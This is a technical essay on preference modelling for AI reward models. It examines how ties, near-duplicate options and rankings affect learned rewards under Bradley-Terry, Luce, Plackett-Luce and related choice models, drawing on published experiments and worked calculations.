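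*Beyond Rubrics* (2026), a study of language models as judges, uses RewardBench 2 but leaves out the ties because they don't fit the study's evaluation setting. Each prompt in the rest of the benchmark has one right answer and three wrong ones.

### What a draw between chatbots means

Public voting sites collect large numbers of ties from people. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists the four possible votes as a win for either model, a tie, and "both are bad". The site uses the votes to rank models on a leaderboard.

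Leaderboards often treat a draw as evidence that two models are equally able. Under the Elo system, which comes from chess, a model rated 200 points above its opponent has an expected score of 0.76. A draw counts as 0.5, so the higher-rated model loses points and the lower-rated one gains them.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, argue that it is a mistake to treat a draw as evidence that two models are equally good, because a draw often means that the question was easy. They studied three datasets of 106,000, 24,000 and 30,000 votes, of which about 30 to 40 per cent were draws. For each vote in turn, they predicted the result from the current ratings and then updated the ratings. Ignoring draws in the updates made the predictions more accurate in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and rating system, even though draws still had to be predicted. Leaving out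 the same number of votes at random did not help.

The improvements were small. For example, accuracy with Bradley-Terry ratings on the set of search questions rose from 46.3 to 47.3 per cent. The average relative gain was largest for Elo, at 3.0 per cent. It was smallest, at 0.5 per cent, for TrueSkill, the only one of the four systems whose model includes a draw threshold. The experiment is therefore good evidence against counting a draw as half a win, but weaker evidence that draws contain no information about ability.

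Tang and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade 3,000 questions from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on questions graded 0 for difficulty, and 1.35 times as likely on those graded 0 for subjectivity. The gap between the two models' ratings made almost no difference to the chance of a draw. Even in the tenth of comparisons with the widest gaps, draws were only 4 to 11 per cent less likely.

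Davidson's model predicts something similar to that last finding, so the finding is weaker evidence against the usual view than it seems. If equal models draw 35 per cent of the time, Davidson's model predicts draws in 32 per cent of comparisons at a gap of 174 Elo points, a relative fall of 8 per cent, and in 26 per cent at 347 points. Tang and colleagues report the gaps as percentiles, not points, so we can't tell whether the gaps were wide enough to distinguish the two explanations. They also describe only three outcomes, so it is unclear how they treated "both are bad" votes. If they counted these as draws, some of the draws reflect two failures on a hard question.

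Their argument is about rating models, whereas a reward model scores individual responses. If two chatbots both give the capital of France correctly, the draw is little evidence of which is more capable, but a reward model should learn from it that the two answers are equally good. The evidence on difficulty is still a reason not to use one value of ν or one threshold for every prompt, since people seem to call draws more readily on some questions than on others.

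## What near-identical options do to the learned reward

Equally good options cause more trouble when they appear together in a longer list. Suppose three of the four replies users see are nearly the same. People who like that kind of reply spread their clicks over the three, while those who prefer the fourth all click on it. A system that models each click as a Boltzmann choice can then assign the highest reward to the fourth reply, even if fewer people prefer it.

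### Luce's assumption

The error comes from the independence of irrelevant alternatives, in the form that the psychologist Duncan Luce gave it in 1959. For any two options x and y, and any two choice sets S and T that contain both,

P(x | S) / P(y | S) = P(x | T) / P(y | T).

The Boltzmann model always satisfies this, because the denominators cancel.

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem using three guesses at a person's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". Half the population prefers dogs and half prefers cats, so "dog" and "cat" each get half the picks when people choose between them, which gives them equal rewards. "Feline" means the same as "cat", so it should have the same reward.

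| Options shown | Boltzmann prediction | What people would plausibly do |
|---|---|---|
| dog, cat | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| dog, cat, feline | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |

The model predicts that adding a synonym for "cat" will make a third of the people who would have picked "dog" pick one of the two cat words instead. If a system instead infers rewards from the picks in the last column, it scores "dog" above "cat" by log 2, or 0.69 (with β at 1), although the two animals are equally popular.

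The same thing can happen with one person. Omar values the accurate draft A and the kind draft B equally. Suppose he also sees A′, a light rewording of A. If he first decides between accuracy and kindness and then picks a draft, he will choose B half the time and A and A′ a quarter of the time each. The system will again learn a lead of 0.69 for B, and more data will reduce the uncertainty in that estimate without correcting it.

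The problem in the random utility version of the model is the assumption that each option's error is independent. Someone who overrates A at a given moment will probably overrate A′ too, so the two don't get separate chances to beat B.

### An experiment with four responses

Xu and colleagues tested this on a reward model. They used a single prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", and report that other prompts gave similar results. GPT-3.5 usually answered in one short sentence, while GPT-4 added some information about Oppenheimer. They sampled 100 responses from each model for training and validation, and another 100 from each for testing.

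They then built two training sets of 800 queries. In the first, each query had one response from each model. In the second, each query had one GPT-3.5 response and three GPT-4 responses. They also used GPT-4 as the annotator. With probability 0.3 they told it to pick the best response for someone who wanted a concise answer, and with probability 0.7 for someone who wanted to learn more. In both training sets, it picked a GPT-4 response about 70 per cent of the time.

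The concise response won about 30 per cent of the time against three informative responses, as it did against one, which already violates Luce's assumption. Under that assumption, a response that wins 30 per cent of the time against one informative response should win only 0.3 / (0.3 + 3 × 0.7), or 12.5 per cent, against three.

The researchers fitted a reward model, based on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, to each training set and tested it on 1,000 new pairs.

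| Responses per training query | Accuracy on test pairs | Response that usually scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 70% | GPT-4 (the majority's choice) |
| 4 | below 50% | GPT-3.5 |

An accuracy of 70 per cent is about the best possible, since a reward model that always scores GPT-4 higher will fail to match the 30 per cent of picks that went the other way. The second reward model's accuracy was below 50 per cent, which is worse than guessing. The two training sets were based on the same preferences and differed only in how many informative responses each query contained.

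This is a small demonstration with simulated annotators, and its language models are all long out of date. But the result follows from the formula used to fit the reward, so it doesn't depend on how capable the models were.

### How the majority loses

Let p be the share of people who prefer the informative kind. If they pick at random among three informative responses, each gets p/3 of the picks, and the concise response gets 1 − p. The fitted rewards have to reproduce these shares, so the concise response scores higher whenever

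1 − p > p/3, which means p < 3/4.

With p = 0.7, each informative response gets a share of 0.233 and the concise one gets 0.3. The concise response therefore leads by log(0.3/0.233) = 0.25. In a two-response query, the shares are 0.7 and 0.3, and the informative response correctly leads by log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85.

In general, showing k near-copies subtracts log k from the lead that the response would have in a pairwise query.

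| Near-copies of the majority's response | Majority needed for it to score higher | Its learned lead when p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.85 |
| 2 | 67% | 0.15 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.25 |
| 9 | 90% | −1.35 |

Even a lead of 0.25 for the wrong response matters, since training can turn a small difference in reward into a near-certainty.

The threshold is three quarters because three of the four responses are of the informative kind, and the Boltzmann model predicts that they would get that share of the picks if all four had the same reward. A share of 70 per cent therefore implies that the informative kind has a slightly lower reward than the other response.

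When a language model writes the options itself, this effect can train it to produce the type of message that most people don't prefer. Xu and colleagues simulated a population in which 60 per cent of people preferred one type of message, and a starting model that already produced that type 80 per cent of the time. Models trained on pairs consistently produced the preferred type, while models trained on larger sets consistently produced the other. Because the starting model writes the preferred type so often, that type fills an average of 66 per cent of the places in four-message queries that contain both types, so 60 per cent support isn't enough to give it the higher reward.

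Most preference datasets use pairs and so avoid this error. But people sometimes choose from larger sets, for example when a language model suggests several replies to a customer service agent, who sends one. Xu and colleagues suggest that developers could convert such a choice into several pairwise choices, but warn that this may have its own flaws.

Converting each choice into three pairwise wins, one over each response that wasn't chosen, doesn't help. Each pick of the concise response then produces three wins over informative responses, but each pick of an informative response produces only one win over the concise one. The concise response ends up with 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 wins for every 0.7 losses, so its learned lead is log(0.9/0.7), the same 0.25 as before. The developer would have to count each pick only once against the other kind, which requires knowing which responses are near-copies.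 The standard models of ties don't solve the problem either, because they describe answers about two options at a time.

Near-identical options can also distort some training methods that use only pairwise comparisons. Inclusive learning, which aims to reflect the range of opinion in a population, uses the language model's own log-probability for a response as its reward. If 60 per cent of people prefer the first of two ideas, training pushes the model to make each wording of that idea 1.5 times as likely as each wording of the second. But if the first idea has 10 possible wordings and the second has 100, the model expresses the first only 15/(15 + 100), or 13 per cent, of the time. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers, because a long answer has more possible wordings. When trained on pairs, ordinary RLHF and DPO avoid this particular problem because they adjust the starting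 model's probabilities instead of treating probability itself as the reward.

### Discounting similar options

One repair is to change the choice model so that similar options share their votes. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, trace the complaint about duplicates back to the economist Gerard Debreu in 1960, and propose a version of the Boltzmann model for robot trajectories:

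P(x | S) ∝ exp(r(x)) / Σ s(x, x′).

The sum runs over every option x′ in S, including x itself. The similarity s is 1 for identical options and falls towards 0 as their features diverge. "Cat" and "feline" each have a total similarity of 2, and "dog" has 1. With equal rewards, "dog" has a weight of 1 and the other two have 1/2 each, which gives the plausible shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

The model also corrects the Oppenheimer result. If the three informative responses count as identical, their combined weight equals that of a single response, and the learned lead returns to 0.85. If they count as only half similar, each has a total similarity of 2, and the lead is 0.44, which understates the majority's preference but gives the right order.

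Bobu and colleagues tested the idea by asking people recruited online to choose a path around an obstacle on a grid. A control group saw one good path on the left and one on the right, and 47.5 per cent chose the left. A second group saw the same two paths plus two more on the right, similar to the one already there.

| | Share choosing the left path in the second group |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann prediction | 23% |
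| LESS prediction | 47.5% |
| Observed | 41% |

The observed share differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction. The second group had only 37 people, so the true share could plausibly be from about 26 to 56 per cent. The result is good evidence that near-copies don't attract votes as separate options would, but they could still have some effect on the left path's share.

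LESS requires the designer to choose which features define similarity and how quickly it falls with distance. It can also be less reliable than the Boltzmann model. When Bobu and colleagues pooled demonstrations from 12 people teaching a robot arm, the results from LESS varied more across different samples of the possible trajectories.

In text, a crude measure of similarity would treat "Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize" and "Oppenheimer never won a Nobel Prize" as near-copies because they share most of their words. It would then discount the correct answer for resembling a wrong one, although hardly anybody would hesitate between them.

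Economists have older fixes that don't need a measure of similarity. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) describes the nested logit, in which the modeller sorts options into groups and assumes independence only within a group and between whole groups. The mixed logit, which *MixDPO* (2026) applies to preference training, lets rewards vary from person to person. It suits the Oppenheimer data well because, if 70 per cent of people strongly prefer informative answers, the model predicts that about 70 per cent will pick one, however many copies they see.

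### Marking every acceptable response

Another remedy is to let annotators mark as many responses as they like. Someone who prefers informative answers can then mark all three instead of splitting a vote among them.

To learn which kind of response people prefer, the developer has to ask annotators to mark every response that is tied for best. If annotators instead mark every acceptable response, the concise answer about Oppenheimer could get marks from all of them, because it is correct, while the informative ones get marks from only 70 per cent.

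Suppose annotators do that, and 70 per cent mark the three informative responses while 30 per cent mark the concise one. The result still depends on how the system uses the marks.

| How the system reads the marks | Learned lead of the informative kind |
|---|---|
| Each response gets a separate yes or no | 1.69 |
| Each marked response beats each unmarked one | 0.85 |
| Each annotator has one vote, split among the marked responses | −0.25 |
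| Each annotator chooses one of the 15 possible sets of responses | −0.57 |

The first two readings give the right order for any number of copies. The third brings back the original error.

The last reading enlarges the choice set as the defenders propose, with each set of marks standing for the average reward of the responses in it. It fails because the list of possible answers is itself full of near-copies. Seven of the 15 sets contain only informative responses, but annotators only ever use one of those seven. When all rewards are equal, informative responses make up three quarters of the average set, so the threshold is again 3/4. The system still reverses the majority's preference, even though this encoding allows ties. Letting people report ties therefore solves the problem only if the model of their answers drops Luce's assumption or evaluates each response separately.

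*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option in a list. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option stopped the other options from affecting the probabilities, but made the answers less accurate. Human annotators may behave differently.

### When a different option reverses the result

Voting theorists use the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives" for a different property, which requires a group's choice between two options to depend only on how its members compare those two. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) point out in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that a Bradley-Terry reward model satisfies Luce's property by construction, but training with it violates the voting property.

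In their example, two of five people prefer red to blue and three prefer blue to red, so blue wins. When green is added, the first two people rank the colours red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. Nobody has changed their mind about red and blue, but the Borda count now gives red 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. A Bradley-Terry fit gives the same order, with red 0.30 above blue, and predicts that red will beat blue 58 per cent of the time, when it actually does so 40 per cent of the time. This error occurs even though green is not a copy of another colour and people compare only two colours at a time.

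Maura-Rivero and colleagues simulated both cases by training Gemma 2, a language model with two billion parameters, to name a favourite colour. Each dataset had 2,048 comparisons drawn from the five people's rankings. They compared ordinary RLHF with a method that approximates a maximal lottery, a set of probabilities over the options that no other set would beat in an average majority vote.

| Colours in the data | Ordinary RLHF | Maximal-lottery method |
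|---|---|---|
| Red, blue | Almost always blue | Almost always blue |
| Red, blue, green | Almost always red | Almost always blue |

The simulation confirms the arithmetic in a real but very simple training run, with one-word answers and no penalty for drifting from the starting model.

It is debatable whether red is the wrong answer. Red is everyone's first or second choice, while two people put blue last. If first, second and third places were worth 2, 1 and 0 to each person, red would be worth 1.4 on average and blue 1.2. The maximal lottery would still choose blue, even if those two people hated it. But the comparisons don't show that the places have those values, and the developer may have included green by accident.

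Marking doesn't fully avoid this problem either. If all five people mark only their favourite, blue wins by three marks to two. If they mark their top two once green is an option, red wins by five to three.

Near-copies can also distort pairwise data when annotators disagree. If a single person's choices follow Bradley-Terry, fitting the model to enough comparisons recovers that person's rewards however many copies are in the pool. For a mixed population, *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) constructs a counterexample with three responses, X, Y and Z. The columns give each response's chance of beating the others, with one half for a comparison against itself.

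| Response | Against X | Against Y | Against Z | Total | Total after adding a copy of Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| Y | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| Z | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 1.91 |

The fitted rewards rank the responses in the same order as the totals. X scores highest at first, but Y does better than X against Z, so adding a copy of Z moves Y into first place. The majority preferences form a cycle, so no response is clearly the right winner, but adding a copy of the last-placed response is no reason to switch from X to Y. A maximal lottery would choose X and Z about 42 per cent of the time each and Y about 15 per cent. After Z was copied, its two versions would share its 42 per cent.

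Procaccia and colleagues propose a repair based on a similar idea to LESS. Their method weights each response by the share of all possible responses that lie closer to it than to any other response in the data. Adding a near-copy then mostly takes weight from the original.

The researchers tried this on descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions, then judged them in the role of annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-copies changed the highest-scoring topic from romance to art under the standard method, but barely changed the scores under the weighted method. The researchers designed the example to contain clusters of similar answers, and they say it doesn't show how common near-copies are in real preference data.

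## What a ranking adds to a single choice

In the Oppenheimer experiment, the annotator only named a favourite among the four responses. If it had ranked them, the concise response would have come first when brevity mattered and probably last when detail mattered. A developer could then have seen that the other three belonged together. Defenders of the choice model treat a ranking as one more answer a person can choose. How much a ranking adds depends on how the modeller grounds it and what the developer wants to learn.

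### Grounding a ranking in behaviour

Suppose drafts A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Under the defenders' method, each of the six possible rankings must represent a behaviour.

Grounding each ranking in its top draft loses the lower order, because A-B-C and A-C-B both stand for A.

A ranking can also be grounded in a lottery whose weights fall by rank. Suppose a ranking stands for sending its first draft half the time, its second a third of the time and its third a sixth of the time. If A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0, then A-B-C is worth 2/2 + 1/3 + 0 = 1.33 on average, A-C-B is worth 1.17 and C-B-A is worth 0.67. The correct order has the highest average for any weights that fall by rank, because swapping a better draft into a higher place always raises the average.

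The weights are arbitrary. Those above make A-C-B and B-A-C equally good, but with weights of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, A-C-B is worth 1.65 and B-A-C only 1.10. People who rank drafts don't have either lottery in mind, so a modeller has no obvious way to choose between them. The encoding also conflicts with the ordinary model of a single choice. With β at 1 and the first set of weights, the encoding predicts that a person ranks A first 42 per cent of the time, but the Boltzmann model predicts that they would pick A as their favourite 67 per cent of the time.

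### A ranking as several choices

The Plackett-Luce model needs no weights. The person picks the best of the three drafts, sets it aside, and then picks the better of the other two. With β at 1, the probability of ranking K options in the order c₁, c₂, …, c_K is

P(c₁, c₂, …, c_K) = Πᵢ [ exp(r(cᵢ)) / Σ exp(r(cⱼ)) ],

where the sum runs over the options not yet placed, including cᵢ. For A-B-C, this gives

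7.39/(7.39 + 2.72 + 1) × 2.72/(2.72 + 1) = 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49.

| Ranking | Grounded in top draft | Lottery (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) | Plackett-Luce |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| A, C, B | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| B, A, C | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| B, C, A | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| C, A, B | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| C, B, A | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

In the last column, the probabilities of the three rankings that place A above B add up to 0.73, which is the probability Bradley-Terry gives for A being chosen over B. The two probabilities are equal however many other drafts are on the list.

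The formula applies Jeon and colleagues' rule for combining separate pieces of feedback to two choices by one person. The choice model can therefore cover rankings without any additions, provided that it treats a ranking as several choices. But Plackett-Luce, like Rao and Kupper's model of ties, doesn't fit the stricter recipe, in which each answer is one choice that stands for a fixed mixture of behaviours. Under that recipe, doubling every reward would exactly double the log of the ratio between the probabilities of A-B-C and B-A-C, but under Plackett-Luce the log more than doubles, from 0.81 to 1.89.

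The Plackett-Luce model assumes that people rank from the top down. Someone who instead repeatedly removes the worst remaining draft, with the same kind of Boltzmann errors, would produce B-A-C with probability 0.18 and A-C-B with probability 0.22, the reverse of the figures in the table. The model also gives no probability to rankings with ties, so Omar would still have to put one of his two equal drafts first.

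### How much faster a system learns

A pick from four drafts has four possible results, so it can convey at most 2 bits of information, where a bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. A ranking of all four has 24 possible results and can convey at most 4.6 bits. These are upper limits, and some of the variation between answers is error, so the number of answers a system needs is a more useful measure.

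*PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (Saha and Gopalan, 2018) studies a system that looks for the best of n options. In each round, the system shows k of them to a Plackett-Luce chooser, who responds. With probability at least 1 − δ, the system must find a near-best option, meaning one that would beat the true best with probability above 1/2 − ε.

| Answer in each round | Rounds needed, at minimum, grow in proportion to |
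|---|---|
| The best of k options | (n/ε²) · ln(1/δ) |
| The top m of k options, in order | (n/(mε²)) · ln(1/δ) |

If the person only names a winner, the rate of learning doesn't depend on k, the number of options shown. Showing ten options instead of two doesn't make learning faster, because each option has more rivals and wins less often. Having the person rank the top m reduces the number of rounds by a factor of m, and Saha and Gopalan give algorithms that achieve this up to logarithmic factors. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) finds the same saving when the goal is to put all n options in order.

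Under Plackett-Luce, a ranking of the top m options is equivalent to m successive picks. So if collecting rankings cuts the number of rounds by a factor of m, the total number of picks stays about the same. The gain comes from getting several picks out of one set of options, and its practical value depends on whether people find the extra picks easier than reading a new set.

These rates leave out constant factors, which we can calculate when the options are nearly equal. An answer's Fisher information measures how precisely it lets us estimate unknown quantities, and doubling it halves the number of answers needed for the same precision. A pick from k nearly equal options carries (k − 1)/k units, so a comparison of two carries 1/2 and no pick can carry more than 1. A ranking's information is the sum of the information from its successive picks. The table converts the information in picks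 and rankings into an equivalent number of ordinary comparisons.

| Options shown | Value of one pick | Value of a full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 comparison | 1.0 comparison |
| 3 | 1.3 comparisons | 2.3 comparisons |
| 4 | 1.5 comparisons | 3.8 comparisons |
| 9 | 1.8 comparisons | 12.3 comparisons |

A ranking of four drafts gives about two and a half times as much information as a single choice from the same four, if the Plackett-Luce model is correct and the person chooses the last places as carefully as the first.

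### Splitting a ranking into pairs

Developers who collect rankings often don't fit Plackett-Luce to them. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, annotators ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. As Lambert explains, the developers then split each ranking into all of its pairs (6 for four responses, 36 for nine) and trained on those pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.

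*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, reports that shuffling all these pairs into one dataset made the reward model overfit in a single pass. When a prompt has nine responses, each response appears in eight pairs, so one pass over the data uses it eight times. The developers instead kept all the pairs from each prompt in one training batch and averaged their losses. Lambert adds that without this averaging, prompts with more responses would dominate training because they produce more pairs.

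The pairs also partly repeat each other, since ranking A above B and B above C already implies ranking A above C. When the responses are nearly equal, the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine give only about as much information as 11 independent comparisons.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, compare splitting with fitting the whole ranking. They assume that rankings follow Plackett-Luce and that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. With n rankings and a permitted failure probability of δ, they prove that the error in the rewards from splitting is at most proportional to

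√((d + log(1/δ)) / n),

so halving this bound takes about four times as many rankings. Their bound for fitting the whole ranking is worse by a factor of K², where K is the number of responses in each ranking, but they think the proof is loose. With enough data, the whole-ranking method is the more precise of the two.

The difference is small for nearly equal responses. Splitting needs 4 per cent more rankings to reach the same precision with three responses, 6 per cent more with four and 14 per cent more with nine, by the same kind of calculation as in the last table. The increase stays below about a third even for very long rankings. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, it is under 10 per cent for each of the three gaps.

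Splitting can even be better when Plackett-Luce is wrong. In the Oppenheimer example, suppose 70 per cent of people rank the concise response last, 30 per cent rank it first, and everyone orders the three informative responses at random.

| What the developer fits | Learned lead of the informative kind | Support it needs to score higher |
|---|---|---|
| Top pick only | −0.25 | 75% |
| Whole ranking, by Plackett-Luce | 1.37 | 41% |
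| Ranking split into pairs | 0.85 | 50% |

Rankings correct the reversal that single picks caused, but the Plackett-Luce model overcorrects. It counts three independent losses when somebody ranks the concise response last, but only one win when somebody ranks it first. The informative kind could therefore get the higher reward with only 41 per cent support. Splitting each ranking into pairs gives the same lead as two-response queries would, because each ranking compares the concise response once with each of the other three.

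Neither method helps with responses that annotators rarely see. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible responses in which a system that chooses the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however much data it has. A cautious system avoids this loss by lowering the scores of responses with little data. The problem uses pairwise data, but they note that the same gap exists for longer rankings.

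### What pairs can't show about a group

So far, a ranking has mostly saved time. It may also let a developer learn things that no number of pairwise comparisons could show. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it.

Three hypothetical groups of people judge drafts A, B and C. In the first group, everyone is indifferent between the drafts. In each of the other two, half the people have rewards that are the reverse of the other half's.

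| Rewards of A, B and C in the group | Every pairwise comparison | Share picking A, B and C from all three |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 for everyone | 50–50 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| 2, 1, 0 for half; 0, 1, 2 for half | 50–50 | 0.38, 0.24, 0.38 |
| 1, 2, 0 for half; 1, 0, 2 for half | 50–50 | 0.24, 0.38, 0.38 |

Pairwise data are identical for all three groups, so a developer who relied on them couldn't tell a group that doesn't care from one that is sharply divided, or know which draft was the compromise. The last column contains only single choices, so the developer needed a larger set of options but didn't need anyone to rank them.

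This holds generally for three options. B beats C in three of the six rankings: A-B-C, B-A-C and B-C-A. In the last two, B is also the best of the three, so

P(A-B-C) = P(B beats C) − P(B is picked from all three).

The same subtraction works for the other five rankings, so single choices from pairs and from the full set determine how common each ranking of three options is. This requires that the same mix of people answers both kinds of question and that each person's ranking doesn't change with the options shown.

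*Learning Correlated Reward Models* uses this identity to study correlations, such as whether people who enjoy one film also tend to enjoy another. It assumes that each person's rewards are drawn from a joint normal distribution. For three or more options, infinitely many sets of averages and correlations produce the same pairwise probabilities. Adding best-of-three choices makes the averages and correlations unique, apart from the usual arbitrary constant and scale.

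This supports the defenders' view that single choices are enough, but it requires them to give up the Boltzmann model. In that model the errors are independent and everyone shares the same underlying rewards, so there are no correlations to learn. The paper's guarantee about how much data is enough also assumes that people rank three options, although single choices would identify the same quantities. The number of rankings required grows roughly with the square of the number of options, and the paper proves that this growth is unavoidable.

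Its experiments show a large benefit when correlations are the only thing to learn. Each model received a simulated person's ranking of four options and predicted which of two other options that person preferred. In one population, every option had the same average reward but preferences were strongly correlated. A model trained on best-of-three choices was right 79 per cent of the time, whereas both the Boltzmann model and a correlated model trained on pairs were right half the time.

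The benefit on real data was much smaller. On one set of sushi rankings, best-of-three training raised accuracy to 68 per cent, from 66 per cent with the Boltzmann model. It made almost no difference for films and jokes. Knowing which options are popular already gave most of the available accuracy. Correlations mattered more when the task was to choose a menu of two kinds of sushi. The Boltzmann model chose two kinds of tuna, which tend to please the same people. The correlated model replaced one with sea urchin, and more people found their favourite on the menu. An assistant that shows a user two drafts faces a similar choice.

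### Mixtures of people

Another approach is to assume that a population contains a few types of people, each with its own reward function. Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, use the example of a robot putting away a banana. The shelf for fruit is full, another holds cooked meals and the third holds toys, so people disagree about where the banana should go. The robot receives rankings of its possible movements without knowing which type of person gave each one. If type m supplies a share αₘ of the data, the probability of a ranking is

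P(ranking) = Σₘ αₘ · Pₘ(ranking),

where Pₘ is the Plackett-Luce probability under that type's rewards.

In simulations by Myers and colleagues, each of 100 pairs of people ranked six trajectories 15 times. The error of a model with two types fell as the rankings accumulated, while the median error of a model with a single type hardly changed. This shows that a developer should allow for more than one type when there are two, but not that the feedback had to be rankings, because both models learned from rankings. Myers and colleagues also ran studies with 50 people, but these compared ways of selecting the ranking queries.

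Their case for rankings is theoretical. Pairwise comparisons can't always separate two types, as the divided groups above illustrate. A theorem from Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, guarantees that rankings of K options can separate M types, except in rare cases, if

M ≤ ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋!,

where the brackets mean rounding down and the exclamation mark is a factorial. This gives two types for rankings of six options, and six types for rankings of eight.

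For separating two types, the number of options matters more than whether people rank them or pick a favourite. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (Zhao and Xia, 2019) proves that rankings of four options are enough, so rankings of six aren't needed. Single choices from sets of two, three and four are also enough, and the proof uses the same subtraction as before to recover the top two places from them. The paper also shows that sets of no more than three options can't always separate two types, even if people rank them.

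If the two types are equally common, single choices from smaller sets, of two and three options, are enough to recover both, as *Learning an arbitrary mixture of two multinomial logits* (2020) explains. For uneven mixtures over three options, the solution is occasionally not unique. With three or more types, the exact conditions for recovery were still unknown when Zhao and Xia wrote.

### When answers have to come from the same person

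All of those theorems assume that each type follows Plackett-Luce. Without that assumption, rankings of four options can contain information that is entirely absent from single choices. Two populations whose members never make mistakes provide an example.

| Population | Half the people rank | The other half rank |
|---|---|---|
| First | A, B, C, D | B, A, D, C |
| Second | A, B, D, C | B, A, C, D |

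Everyone picks A or B from any set that includes either, and the shares are the same in both populations. The only other set is C and D, which splits evenly in both. So no number of separate single choices can distinguish the populations. One person's ranking can, because people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D in the first population and D to C in the second.

Human error makes single choices informative again, as it did for the strength of a preference, but each choice adds little information. Suppose each person assigns their four options rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0, from best to worst, and chooses and ranks according to Plackett-Luce with β = 1. The most useful single choice is then among A, C and D. To tell the populations apart with a 5 per cent chance of error either way, a developer would need about 390 such choices, each from a different person, or about 57 rankings.

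That second figure uses only two facts from each ranking: whether A is above B and whether C is above D. The developer could get both by asking the same person two pairwise questions and recording that the answers came from one person. The developer needs that link between the answers, and a ranking is one way to preserve it. Myers and colleagues themselves suggest collecting a ranking by repeatedly asking for the best option.

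Splitting a ranking into pairs discards the link between choices made by the same annotator. The Bradley-Terry loss does not use that link, even if the pairs share a training batch. This matters little to a developer who wants one reward function for everybody, but a developer who wants to know which preferences go together can lose the information that the annotators' extra work provided.

### Training a language model on ranked choices

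Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, avoid the split by extending DPO to choices from larger sets. They replace Bradley-Terry with a model of choosing the best response or ranking the top few. They try two such models, one of which is the Boltzmann model, extended to rankings by Plackett-Luce.

The other, which they call Mallows-RMJ, uses only the order of the options. It gives an option the probability

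φ^d / (1 + φ + … + φ^(s−1)),

where s is the number of options shown, d is how many of them are truly better, and φ, between 0 and 1, measures how noisy the choices are. With φ at 0.5, the person picks the best, middle and worst of three options with probabilities of 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14, whether their rewards are 2, 1 and 0 or 10, 1 and 0. In training, a smooth approximation replaces the yes-or-no count of better options, so reward gaps do have some effect.

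An eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was trained on responses to UltraFeedback prompts. GPT-4.1-mini judged the trained model's answers against those of older GPT-4 models on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. The table gives win rates in per cent, and the first results column adjusts for answer length.

| Choice model | Feedback | AlpacaEval, length-adjusted | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
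|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | Pairs (ordinary DPO) | 41.2 | 40.2 | 32.6 |
| Boltzmann | Best response | 41.3 | 48.1 | 35.6 |
| Boltzmann | Top two | 40.1 | 47.7 | 35.8 |
| Mallows-RMJ | Pairs | 39.3 | 48.7 | 36.5 |
| Mallows-RMJ | Best response | 39.2 | 51.2 | 36.3 |
| Mallows-RMJ | Top two | 42.0 | 53.0 | 37.2 |

Tang and Feng conclude that top-two feedback generally does better than naming only the best response. Under Mallows-RMJ, it did better on all three measures, though its 1.8-point gain on the unadjusted AlpacaEval score is about one standard error. Under the Boltzmann model, it did better only on Arena-Hard, by 0.2 points, well within the uncertainty of about two points either way.

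Other changes had larger effects. With pairs alone, switching from Boltzmann to Mallows-RMJ raised the unadjusted AlpacaEval score by 8.5 points. Keeping the Boltzmann model but moving from pairs to the best of a larger set raised it by 7.8. The length-adjusted score did not rise by more than 0.1 points in either case, so much of the improvement may reflect longer answers. SimPO, an existing method that uses only pairs, had the highest length-adjusted score in the comparison, 44.2. On a second model, Gemma 2, Mallows-RMJ with top-two feedback scored higher than ordinary DPO on the two unadjusted measures but lower on the adjusted one, 55.6 to 58.0.

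The rankings also came from a reward model that scored every response, so the experiment doesn't test how well the method works with human rankings. Because one preference model supplied all the feedback, there were no types of people to separate and no correlations between them to find, so the experiment could only measure the first kind of gain, faster learning. It didn't test full rankings either, because Tang and Feng expected errors in the lower places to offset some of the extra information.

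## Whether choices can say that an option is bad

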